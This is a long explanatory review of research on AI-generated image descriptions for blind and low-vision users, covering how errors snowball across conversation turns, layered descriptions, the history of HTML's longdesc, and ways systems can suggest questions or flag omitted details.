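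One study tested how an error in an image description affects later answers, using 4,973 conversations in which the first description contained a planted error. A question followed whose correct answer contradicted the error. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, was right 71% of the time when the question was asked on its own, but only 15% of the time after the false description. GPT-4V's accuracy fell much less, from 60% to 52%, and the model sometimes corrected the earlier mistake.

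Because the researchers planted the errors, these results show how much damage a mistake can do, but not how often mistakes happen. Most VisionPal conversations started with a true description and included only one or two questions, so errors had less chance to snowball. Longer conversations are riskier because each answer may add another mistake.

Conversation history can make answers worse even when no errors have been planted in it. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested five open models with the earlier conversation included and with each question asked separately. Including the conversation raised one measure of false content by 11.7 percentage points and lowered the share of the picture's content that the answers covered by 5.7 points. The models tended to repeat and extend their earlier answers, which is especially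 unhelpful to someone trying to learn what the first description left out.

Users can sometimes interrupt this process by telling the model to look at the image again. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,992 six-turn dialogues that introduced a misleading claim in the third turn. Accuracy fell sharply over the next few turns, then recovered significantly when the final question told the model to look closely at the image again. The models could still use the image, but they had been giving more weight to the false text.

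A follow-up question may not help if the software has already discarded the relevant part of the image. Some methods for speeding up models remove much of the image data during the first turn and reuse what remains for later answers. In an example from *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* (2026), a model using one of these methods described a nonexistent baseball bat in a person's hands, and its next answer described the person swinging it.

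A safer way to check an important answer is to start a new chat, send the photo again and ask a question that makes sense on its own, such as "Is there any mould on this cheese?" Asking "Are you sure?" in the original chat can lead the model to justify its previous answer. A new chat removes the old error from the model's input, but the model can still make the same mistake.

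## Does offering a short description and then a longer one work better than waiting for questions?

A layered description starts short and lets the user open longer versions, usually by pressing a button. A user who wants more detail doesn't have to phrase a question or know what is missing.

In the kitchen example, the top layer could be the description the woman already heard. The next might add that the pot contains soup, its burner is on, the coffee machine is to the left of the sink and the fridge is next to the window. One press would give her these four facts, which otherwise took four questions. A last layer might mention the broken glass and the note about the water, so a second press would tell her about the glass even though she never suspected it was there. If she stopped after one press, she could still step on the glass on her way to the coffee machine.

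A question lets the user choose the topic, while a layer leaves that choice to the writer or the model. Recovery through layers therefore depends on different chances:

P(recovery) = m × d × b

Here *m* is the chance that the user opens the longer text, *d* the chance that the text correctly includes the missing detail, and *b*, as before, the chance that the user believes it. Suppose users open the longer text half the time, and it mentions the suitcase by the door in 40% of cases. They hear about the suitcase 20% of the time. If only one user in ten suspects something like a suitcase, and the next two steps each work nine times in ten, users hear about it by asking 8% of the time. Almost everyone knows to ask about the make of the guitar. If nine in ten users do, they hear about it by asking 73% of the time, compared with 20% from a longer text that has the same 40% chance of including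 it.

These values are invented, but they illustrate why a longer second description is more promising when nothing prompts the reader to ask about an omission, and questions are more promising when something does. Pressing a button is also easier than composing a question, which may be why viewers in the video study by Ihorn and colleagues requested descriptions more often than they asked questions.

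### What happened to longdesc

HTML, the language of web pages, had a kind of layered description long before AI models could write one. Its longdesc attribute linked an image to a longer text that supplemented the alt text. In an example from W3C's *HTML5 Image Description Extension (longdesc)* (2015), the alt text of a graph is "Drinks are getting sweeter" and the link leads to a full explanation. (W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, publishes web standards.)

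Few web authors used the `longdesc` attribute. Morris, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Rich Representations of Visual Content for Screen Reader Users*, cite a 2007 analysis of one billion online images, which found that fewer than 0.13% had the attribute. In 96% of those cases, web authors had misused it, for example by leaving it blank, giving an invalid address or linking to the image itself. So at most one image in about 19,000 had a proper long description.

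The 96% figure is open to dispute. Jewett (2008) pointed out that some authors had typed the long description where the address belonged, and that software could have read it aloud. In a much smaller count, Groves found that 79% of longdesc attributes contained an address. But he found only 129 of them across 10,200 web addresses, so the attribute was rare by either count.

Readers also seem to have ignored longdesc. Eggert (2007) relayed an account from Tomas Caspers, a German accessibility expert who had used longdesc properly on his website for more than seven years. The server logs showed practically no visits to the long descriptions. His team replaced them with a message asking readers to write in if they found the feature useful, and received one email, from a blind visitor who tested accessibility for a living. Disabled people also tested about 100 websites for a German award. Quite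 a few of them used longdesc, but no tester followed a longdesc link unless an evaluator pointed it out.

People may still have had a use for longer descriptions. Tekelenburg (2007) replied that it is hardly surprising that users ignore the links if browsers don't reveal them. Many longdesc links also sent users to another page, while *Screen Reader User Survey Results* (Roselli, 2009) reports that screen reader users tended to want the long description on the same page as the image. *Use On-Page Image Descriptions* (Roselli, 2015) reports a strong preference for this in a later survey.

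The group developing HTML5 decided to leave out the longdesc attribute, as 456 Berea Street's *No longdesc attribute in HTML5* reported. W3C brought it back as a separate extension in 2015, requiring that users be able to discover that a description exists and choose not to read it. By 2022 the main HTML standard listed the attribute as obsolete, and Watson (2022) wrote that browsers and screen readers barely supported it any more. In the same exchange, Kerscher (2022), of the DAISY Consortium, an organisation for accessible publishing, recommended putting a longer description in a collapsed section below the image or behind a labelled link. Both methods still present the description in layers, but they show the reader that the longer one exists.

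AI removes the worst of these problems, because a model can write a long description of any picture and an app can offer it immediately after the short one. It is less certain that people will open it, but the VisionPal diary is encouraging, since participants who heard a single sentence usually went on to start a conversation.

### Fourteen people and three buttons

Morris and colleagues studied what people think of layered descriptions that work as intended. They built six alternatives to standard alt text on a small Android tablet and tried three of them with 14 legally blind adults aged 25 to 65.

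The layered version had three buttons, one for each level of detail. In one of the researchers' sample texts, the top level mentions a man, a woman and a baby in Wild West costumes. The next describes their clothes and hats, and the last adds that they appear to be standing in an old-fashioned saloon. Someone who stopped at the top level wouldn't learn where the family was, although location was among the things people in TweetTalk asked about most.

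In the touch version, the tablet spoke a label when the user's finger reached part of the picture. The sound version played music or sound effects, such as cheering at a graduation, while the tablet read the description aloud.

Participants used each version with four new pictures, which represented images from a textbook, social media, a news site and an online shop. After each picture, they rated how confident they were that they understood it. At the end, they ranked the three versions and standard alt text, which the researchers had demonstrated at the start.

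| Version | Mean rank (4 = most preferred) | Median confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3.79 | 4.5 |
| Touch | 2.86 | 4.0 |
| Standard alt text | 2.00 | not rated |
| Added sound | 1.36 | 3.5 |

Eleven of the 14 participants liked layered descriptions best, and the other three ranked them second. Layered descriptions ranked reliably higher than both standard alt text and added sound, but their lead over touch could have been due to chance. Nine participants said they liked choosing how much to hear. One described her everyday experience with alt text as "like all or nothing."

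Participants were also reliably more confident with layers than with touch or sound. But Morris and colleagues didn't test what anyone had understood. They say later studies should, for example by checking whether people can answer questions about the image. The school experiment showed that confidence is a poor substitute for such a test, and layers may encourage false confidence. Someone who has pressed all three buttons has heard the whole description, and can easily assume it covered everything in the image.

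Only the top layer was meant to match standard alt text, so the layered version also offered more information. Participants may have liked the extra content as much as the buttons. Separating the two would have required testing a single long description containing everything in the three layers.

### Missing things without knowing it

The touch version shows that users can miss information when they have to find it themselves. Each picture had only two to five labelled regions, yet some participants didn't find them all. One participant exploring a photo of Mount Rushmore touched only two of the four presidents' faces. She still guessed the monument correctly, but a less famous subject would have been harder to identify.

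Another participant disliked "not knowing how many things are tagged". Four participants suggested adding a short overview of the whole picture, so that someone who missed a region would still get the main point.

In *ImageAssist*, Nair, Zhu and Smith (2023) tested a phone app for exploring pictures by touch. The app divided a picture into areas, some with smaller areas inside them, and could tell the user how many were still unexplored. Nine blind and low-vision people used it after hearing a brief caption, and on average they touched 84% of the areas. They touched 94% when the app also had a menu listing every area by name, and beeps and spoken directions to guide the finger to any of them.

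The menu served as a kind of intermediate level between the caption and the picture. Participants used it most at the beginning, to find out what was there, and at the end, probably to check for anything they had missed. One participant, who did not have the menu in a later round, gave up on some details of a painting, saying, "I just want to get through the picture."

However, the percentages count only areas that Nair and colleagues marked by hand. If they had not marked the broken glass in a kitchen, it would have been missing from both the picture and the menu, and a user who touched everything else would have heard that there were "no more unexplored areas". Layered descriptions carry the same risk, because a user who reaches the last layer learns only that the writer or model has nothing more to add.

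### Charts that open step by step

Layered descriptions suit charts better than photos. A chart's data is finite, so software can include every value in the layers below the overview, but there is no complete list of what a photo contains.

In *Rich Screen Reader Experiences for Accessible Data Visualization*, Zong, Lee and colleagues (2022) arranged charts as trees. The reader starts with a description of the whole chart and presses the down arrow to enter a branch, such as an axis or the legend. Further presses lead to a category or range of values, then to individual data points. The left and right arrows move between items at the same level.

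Thirteen blind and low-vision people tried two of these charts and an ordinary data table. One chart was a set of six small plots, and the other was a scatterplot with menus for jumping to a chosen part. Participants rated how easy each would be to use, with 5 meaning very easy.

| Task | Data table | Set of small plots | Scatterplot with menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding data they already knew they wanted | 3 | 4 | 4 |
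| Browsing without knowing what to look for | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The figures are medians, and the differences between the three formats were too small to be reliable. Still, in every format, participants rated browsing lower than looking something up. One participant said of the table, "If I didn't know what I was looking for, forget it." The layered charts gave people a place to start but no indication of which branch was worth opening.

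Zong and colleagues suggest mentioning unusual values higher up the tree, so readers know where to look further. Similarly, the phone screen reader in *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure* (2026) uses a language model to shorten the description of each group of items on the screen, keeping the information users need to decide whether to open the group or move on.

The same applies to photos. "A tidy kitchen" followed by a "More" button gives the woman no particular reason to press it. If the short version ended with "there is something on the floor", she would know that a detail had been left out and have a very good reason to press the button. But to add those six words, the model has to recognise that the glass matters.

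*A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (Cardia, Angileri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of AI descriptions of scientific images and finds a shift from single alt texts to interactive systems. It concludes that this research has so far had limited impact on real users.

### How many layers, and who decides what goes where?

Morris and colleagues asked participants how many levels should be standard. Just over half chose three. Some preferred two, one suggested three to five, and another said it depends on the picture. More levels let people stop closer to the point where they have heard enough, but each one adds a decision and a press.

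Designers also have to decide whether each level of description should repeat the previous ones. In the study, each level contained only new information, which avoids repetition, but a later level may make little sense by itself. If every level repeats what came before, users can set their screen reader to their preferred length and hear one complete description each time. Three participants liked the idea of a brief version and a detailed one that included it.

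The order of details matters most for what listeners miss, because fewer people will hear each successive layer. One participant wanted details in the order a sighted person notices them. That would help a blind person share a sighted friend's impression of a picture, but it could put a small, hard-to-see piece of glass last. For someone about to walk into the room, hazards should come first. Someone who writes the layers in advance can't know which of these people is listening, but a model can take the user's purpose into account if the user has stated it.

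Another prototype let users add to the content by asking questions about an image, which the software stored with the alt text, along with any answers. The researchers entered the answers themselves, but suggested that the image's author, friends or paid workers could provide them in a released system. Later users heard how many questions there were and could play them. In the Wild West example, someone had asked where the family was and learned about the saloon, while a question about whether the baby was a boy or a girl was still unanswered.

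This gives later visitors an extra layer of description based on earlier visitors' questions. If one person asks about a warning sign in the background, everyone who opens the questions afterwards can hear about it, even if they didn't suspect it was there. It would work best for images that many people look at, such as a news photo. It wouldn't help with a picture the user has just taken of her brother's kitchen, because nobody else will have asked about it. The researchers built this prototype but didn't include it in the user study, so they have no evidence on how many people would listen to other people's questions.

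### Starting short or starting long

The main alternative to layered descriptions is to put everything in one long first description. In the Be My AI diary, first descriptions averaged 85 words in conversations that ended without a follow-up. At 200 words a minute, a description of that length takes about 25 seconds to hear, while a 15-word version takes under five.

Someone going through 20 pictures on social media would need eight and a half minutes to hear the long descriptions, but only a little over three to hear the short ones plus the remaining 70 words for five of the pictures. The listener saves that time by skipping the remaining words for the other 15 pictures, including any details that would have mattered.

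Screen reader users can stop the speech, so a long description doesn't force them to listen to the end. If the most important information comes first, they can hear the opening and move on, much as they would with a short layer. But they have to request the rest of a layered description, whereas a long one continues unless they stop it. This favours the long version for uncued omissions, because someone who has no reason to ask for more may still hear about the glass.

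Long descriptions have other problems. Daniel Hajas, a blind researcher who helped to design the charts, described Apple's spoken chart data as "very play-or-stop" and said it was difficult to get to points in the middle. Long texts also make it easier to forget an important detail among trivial ones. And a longer description isn't necessarily more specific, a distinction central to *When More Words Say Less* (2026). A longer layer might devote 50 words to the pleasant atmosphere of the kitchen and still leave out the glass.

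People disagree about how long the first description should be. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six blind and low-vision people who used AI tools. One wanted "a short description first" and then an option to say "tell me more", because she didn't want "a paragraph every time". Her preference matches the complaints about Be My AI's long opening descriptions, but one VisionPal participant resented getting only a sentence.

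Part of the disagreement comes from people using descriptions for different purposes. *SceneScout* (2025) tested an AI tool that describes street-level photos to blind people. Participants preferred short and medium descriptions for previewing a route, and medium and long ones for exploring an area. They valued being able to change the length to suit how much time they had, how well they knew the place and why they were going there.

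People doing the same task chose different levels of detail. In *WanderGuide* (2025), five blind people explored a building with a robot that described the surroundings. Two used its detailed descriptions most of the time, two used them occasionally, and one never left the medium-length setting. That last person gave the robot 6 out of 7 for being able to explore, while one of the two who mostly used detailed descriptions gave it 4. The higher rating isn't evidence that the medium length was enough, because the person who gave it never heard the detailed descriptions and couldn't take into account what they had missed.

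Layered descriptions also save time only if the user controls when the next layer starts. *TouchScribe* (2026) presents a system that describes objects while a blind person handles them, first briefly and then in more detail. This order helped participants put the details in context, but one said the system was "telling me more than what I needed to know at that moment" and suggested a short pause between descriptions.

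These studies are better evidence of what people prefer than of what they learn. To test learning, an experiment could give different groups the same pictures with one long description, the same text in layers, or a short description and the chance to ask questions, then measure each group's recovery share and time spent. It would have to let people stop whenever they liked, because the main risk of layers is that people won't open them all.

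Until someone runs that experiment, a short description with a clear offer of a longer one seems a sensible default for casual browsing, where missing a detail usually does little harm. A longer first description is safer when someone is about to act on a picture of an unfamiliar place. In either case, the description should mention anything dangerous first.

Adding a longer description can't replace questions, because a person who wants one particular thing may have to listen to everything the model put first. Another participant in the study by Sakib and colleagues complained that AI tools describe the whole scene when she wants a specific item: "I don't need to know there's a table there." A longer description would probably give her more detail about the table. But it can also prompt new questions. Someone who hears that there is a note on the cabinet door can then ask what is written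 on it.

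## Can the system anticipate or suggest the questions users would not think to ask?

A woman who has no reason to ask about the broken glass in her brother's kitchen could still hear about it if the system anticipated or suggested some of the questions. It could do this in four ways.

| Approach | What the system does | What she might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating questions | Answers likely questions in the first description | "The pot contains soup, and the burner under it is on." |
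| Suggesting questions | Offers ready-made questions after the description | "You could ask what is on the floor." |
| Asking for the goal | Finds out what the user wants before describing anything | "What are you about to do?" |
| Listing omissions | Names what the description skipped | "Not described: the floor, a note on a cabinet door." |

All four need a basis for deciding what matters, such as earlier users' questions, the web page around the picture, a fixed list, the user's plans or the model's own judgment. That choice greatly affects which omissions the user hears about.

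### Borrowing questions from earlier users

*Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* tests whether questions that blind people once asked through VizWiz can improve a first description. The researchers stored 491 photos with the questions asked about them. For each new photo, their system found the four most similar stored photos and gave their questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed the model to use the questions as a guide to what matters to users, and to ignore them if they conflicted with the picture. Because the system looks for similar photos, it can help with a photo that nobody has seen before, unlike the stored questions in Morris and colleagues' prototype.

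The test used 92 other photos, and the model did not receive the question the photographer had asked about each one. Researchers then checked whether a description written with the past questions answered that question, and whether an ordinary description did.

| Outcome | Photos |
|---|---|
| Both descriptions answered the hidden question | 57 |
| Only one description answered it | 14 |
| Neither description answered it | 21 |

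The results table lists all 14 split cases (15.2% of the photos) as wins for the past questions. But its totals are 70 questions answered with past questions (76.1%) and 58 without (63.0%), a difference of only 12, so one of the 14 probably favored the ordinary description. The result is still too lopsided to attribute to chance, and past questions fixed about 40% of the ordinary description's failures. The abstract misleadingly presents the 76.1% as the share of questions the system anticipated, when the ordinary description also answered most of those questions.

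In one case, the user wanted to know how much sodium a product contained. The guided description said that no nutritional information was visible, so the user could turn the package round without first asking a pointless question. In another, the guided description correctly anticipated that the user would want to know a thermostat's setting, but gave it as 77 degrees when it was 75. The ordinary description gave 73.

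No blind users judged the descriptions. The researchers preferred the guided one for 54.3% of the photos and the ordinary one for 20.7%, sometimes because the ordinary one included more detail about problems with the photo. Guidance therefore caused some omissions while fixing others. The mix of questions was also artificial, because they came from the collection by Huh and colleagues, which has equal numbers of four types of question. The researchers also acknowledge that the model had probably encountered many of the original VizWiz photos in training, since they have been public since 2018.

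### Why rare questions stay rare

Every hidden question in the test was one a user had thought to ask, so the result shows that past questions can save people the work of asking. It doesn't measure whether those questions bring up things that people would never have asked about.

They could do so in principle, because different people think of different things. Someone who has stepped on glass asks about the floor, and the next person with a similar photo hears about the floor without asking. But this depends on the system finding that question among all the others. Suppose a share *r* of earlier users with similar photos asked about a certain kind of detail, and the system picks *k* of their questions at random. The chance that at least one concerns that detail is:

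1 − (1 − r)^k

If 40% of earlier users asked about cooking instructions and 2% asked about the floor, four questions borrowed at random from them would include cooking instructions 87% of the time and the floor about 8% of the time. These shares are invented, but they illustrate a real pattern, which is that borrowed questions work best for the details that most users would have asked about themselves.

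The researchers plan to give more weight to questions from the most similar photos, and to build a personal collection from each user's conversations. This collection should make descriptions more relevant, but it would be unlikely to raise questions the user hadn't thought of. To catch broken glass, it would make more sense to search a larger pool and favour questions whose answers could prevent an injury, even if hardly anyone has asked them.

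### Taking hints from the web page

The kind of website a picture appears on is evidence of why someone might be looking at it. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about seven kinds of sources, from news sites to online textbooks. When shopping for clothes, participants wanted colour first, then details such as sleeve length and how the garment fitted the model. On an employer's website they wanted facial expressions, because they would take unhappy-looking staff as a reason not to apply. Participants asked about damage, such as scratches on a second-hand item, only when shopping.

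Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024), in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, built a browser extension that uses this kind of evidence. When they first gave GPT-4V the whole page along with the picture, it tended to summarise the article instead of describing the image. So the extension scores each piece of text on the page first:

relevance = 0.55 × nearness + 0.10 × position + 0.35 × match

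Nearness is how close the text is to the picture. Position gives text beside the picture a slight advantage over text above or below it, and match is another model's estimate of how well the text fits the picture. GPT-4V then keeps only the words and phrases that correspond to something visible and uses them to write a long description and a short one.

Twelve blind and low-vision people compared the context-aware descriptions with ordinary ones. They preferred the context-aware version 76% of the time for pictures the researchers had chosen, and for 16 of the 24 pictures they chose themselves. On a page selling a sofa, the ordinary description covered the curtains, the rug and the flowers on a side table. Ten of the 12 preferred the context-aware description, which covered the sofa's fabric, wood and cushions. The other two liked hearing about the room, and one of them wanted to judge how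 the sofa would go with other furniture.

Those two had a purpose that the page didn't reveal, and for them the better-focused description created new omissions. Similarly, the context-aware description of a news photo named Prince Harry and Meghan Markle but left out that they were walking side by side with serious expressions. Participants rarely opened the long descriptions, so they were unlikely to find such details there.

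Context can also make mistakes harder to catch. Adding it didn't increase the share of inaccurate sentences, but participants found the descriptions more believable. One participant trusted them more because they repeated details from the page. That match is weak evidence of accuracy, since the system took the details from the page. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel warn that this added trust may make the remaining errors riskier.

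None of this helps with a photo the user has just taken. A photo of a kitchen, for example, has no headline or product listing from which the system could infer that someone is about to walk in barefoot.

### GenAssist asks and answers its own questions

Huh, Peng and Pavel (2023), in *GenAssist*, went further and had software ask a series of questions about each picture. They designed the system for blind people who create images with AI. The user types a prompt, such as "a young chef is cooking dinner for his parents", receives four candidate pictures and has to choose one without seeing them. In an early interview, one creator who had tried to choose by asking questions said, "I don't know what to ask."

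GenAssist gets its questions from three sources. GPT-4 turns the prompt into questions, such as whether the parents it mentions are in the picture. A fixed list covers the setting, subjects, objects, emotion, likely use, medium, lighting, perspective, colours and errors. GPT-4 also uses a short caption of each picture to write ten questions that a blind person might ask about it. Other models answer the questions from the picture, and GPT-4 condenses the answers into a description of each picture and a comparison of all four. Users can also browse the individual questions and answers in tables, or add a question of their own.

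Twelve blind and low-vision creators compared GenAssist with a simpler tool that gave them a caption, a list of objects and the chance to ask questions. When interpreting ready-made pictures, all 12 asked questions with the simpler tool and only one did with GenAssist. When making their own pictures, nine asked questions with the simpler tool and none did with GenAssist. One participant liked that GenAssist "asks questions that I haven't thought of but are still important".

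The comparison of the pictures brought up at least one detail that hardly anyone would have asked about. A participant had requested a picture of a woman texting in her kitchen while the food was smoking. The comparison showed that in some of the pictures the woman herself was smoking, so the participant reworded the prompt.

The fall in follow-up questions is weaker evidence, because people can feel well informed when they aren't, as in the school experiment. One participant said he hadn't asked anything because the captions had already given him the big picture.

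Huh and colleagues also counted how many kinds of information each description got right. GenAssist averaged 2.41 per picture, sighted describers 2.47 and a standard caption 0.73. That is impressive for 2023 models, but the count covered only the kinds of information on GenAssist's own list of questions, so it couldn't reveal anything the list had missed.

Having a question on the list doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. GenAssist asked about errors in every picture, but it reported them in only five of 80 AI-generated pictures and identified them correctly in three. One sighted describer noted that all four pictures in a set had something wrong with the fingers or clothing. Current models would do better, but a false "None" in the row for errors could still reassure a creator whose picture shows six-fingered hands.

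### Suggestions to choose from

Each row of GenAssist's tables starts with a ready-made question, so the tables also show how people use such questions. Five of the 12 participants looked through every table, and the other seven skipped what didn't interest them. One participant was choosing a picture of plastic pollution and changed his mind when he reached the answers about colour, because he wanted a colourful picture.

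An image description app could suggest a few follow-up questions as buttons, whereas Google's TalkBack has users speak or type their own. With buttons, users don't have to word the questions themselves, and the suggestions may cover subjects they hadn't considered.

Whether suggested questions go beyond what users would think to ask depends on who or what writes them. GenAssist's caption-based questions came from a model that had only the caption. They included one about the view outside because the caption mentioned a window. A model given only the kitchen description would likewise produce questions about the pot, the stove and the table, which the woman could have thought of herself.

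A writer who can see the picture isn't limited in this way. Half of the crowd workers who wrote questions for Naik and colleagues saw the image as well as its description. Their questions varied less with the type of website than the others' did, which suggests that the picture influenced what they asked. The researchers regard this as a distortion, because people tend to ask whether there is a dog only when they can see one. But the distortion is useful for suggested questions, because someone who can see the glass can suggest asking about the floor. The study compared only broad types of question, such as "who" and "where", so we can't tell from it how many omissions such suggestions would address.

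A good suggested question gives away the answer. "Is there broken glass on the floor?" takes longer to hear than "There's broken glass on the floor" and is less useful, so a system that has detected a hazard should just mention it. Suggestions make more sense for long or optional information, as in "Read the note on the cabinet door?"

Suggested questions also take time to hear. Four suggestions of eight words each add about ten seconds at 200 words a minute, or more than three minutes over 20 pictures. An app could reduce the listening time by putting them behind a button, but the people with no reason to want more would be the least likely to press it. Suggestions may also narrow what people ask. In the bicycle experiment, students overrated the features they had read about, and users could similarly assume that four suggested questions cover everything important.

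A false suggestion can mislead users as well as waste their time. The simpler tool in the GenAssist study sometimes listed objects that weren't in the picture, such as a lollipop. When one participant asked where the lollipop was, the tool replied, "In the man's mouth."

### Asking what the user wants to do

A system that asks for the user's goal doesn't have to guess it from a photo or a web page. The question would also prompt the woman to say she is about to walk in barefoot and make coffee, which she might not think to mention otherwise.

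Participants in the Be My AI diary study disliked having to hear a general description first, and *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* calls for replies that anticipate users' goals. For *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about how a person's goal and the source of the image together affect what they want to hear. According to *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, the interviewees wanted some details in every situation, including who is in the picture, their facial expressions and the type of location, but wanted others, such as hair colour, only in some situations. So an app could always give the first kind of detail and use the person's goal to choose among the rest.

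Xie and colleagues found that an early version of Be My AI had trouble following through on a task even after acknowledging what the user wanted, and often failed to suggest the next step. A human volunteer, by contrast, will say when a room is too dark and ask the user to turn on a light. Newer models are probably better at this.

A stated goal can also make a description leave out everything unrelated to it, as happened to the rest of the room with the sofa page. A model that interprets "make coffee" too narrowly will describe where the coffee machine is and leave out the lit burner. Asking for a goal also does little for someone who is just looking at a friend's holiday photo.

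*Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* argues that making people supply extra information would undermine the convenience of taking a picture. This is a fair objection to requiring users to answer a question before every photo, but it is weak against an optional box or a saved instruction. A user could tell the app once to mention anything she might trip over, burn herself on or cut herself on. The instruction would require no extra effort on later photos and would cover hazards she had never thought of individually.

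### Saying what was left out

A list of omissions can be very short because it only has to name topics. "Not described: the floor" takes less than two seconds to hear, and it lets the woman know the description left out the floor, which gives her a reason to ask about it.

The system can also correct what users conclude when a description doesn't mention something. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), a participant who wanted to enter a chapel on her own took a photo to find out whether anyone was inside. The description didn't mention any people, so she concluded that the chapel was empty. She may have been right, but a description can leave people out, and a photo can miss the back pews. A description such as "No people visible, but the photo shows only the front of the chapel" would have told her that someone could still be inside.

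Getting the list is difficult because a model that treated the glass as unimportant the first time may leave it off again. Comparing several descriptions of the same picture is one way around this. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) collected nine descriptions of each picture, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another model broke them into single facts and sorted these into agreements, disagreements and "unique mentions", which only some of the models had included. For one living room, only GPT-4o mentioned the books on a shelf and only Gemini mentioned a television. Each unique mention is something the other models left out, unless the model that mentioned it made it up.

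Fifteen blind and low-vision people used this summary, together with a merged description, to look for unreliable claims. They flagged an average of 2.62 claims per picture, compared with 0.53 when they had a single description, and rated the information as less reliable. Eleven liked the summary best.

The experiment was about errors, though, and didn't test whether participants learned of anything a single description had omitted. When a participant said "I feel like something's missing", Chen and colleagues classed the comment as irrelevant, which was reasonable for a count of unreliable claims. Lack of detail was the most common reason participants distrusted a single description, but the published examples concern obvious gaps, such as a medicine's dosage or the x-axis of a graph.

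Extra descriptions help more when the models behave more differently. Suppose any one description has a 20% chance of mentioning the glass. If all nine descriptions were independent, the chance that at least one mentioned it would be 87%. If each model made the same choice every time, there would be only three independent chances, and the figure would fall to 49%. If all three models had also learned to mention the same details, it would stay at 20%. Nobody has measured where real models fall in this range for details like broken glass.

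With a fixed checklist, such as the eight standard questions from TweetTalk, the model doesn't choose the topics. The interviews by Stangl and colleagues offer another starting point, because for each of the seven kinds of sources, at least one participant wanted to know about people, objects and text. Checking for text would have caught the note about the water but not the glass, since the interviews were mainly about images on websites and in documents, where users don't need to look out for hazards underfoot.

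Like borrowed questions, lists based on what blind people say they want can miss details they don't know exist. One participant in those interviews didn't know that the computer adapter in a picture had a lightning bolt drawn on it until the sighted interviewer told him. "I definitely want that detail," he said. A good checklist would therefore combine blind people's priorities with what sighted people notice when they compare pictures with their descriptions.

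For a photo of an unfamiliar room, such a list might cover the floor, people, writing and anything hot. For each item, the system would need to be able to report what it found, that it found nothing, or that it can't tell. Without the last option, a photo that cuts off half the floor could produce the falsely reassuring reply "Floor: clear".
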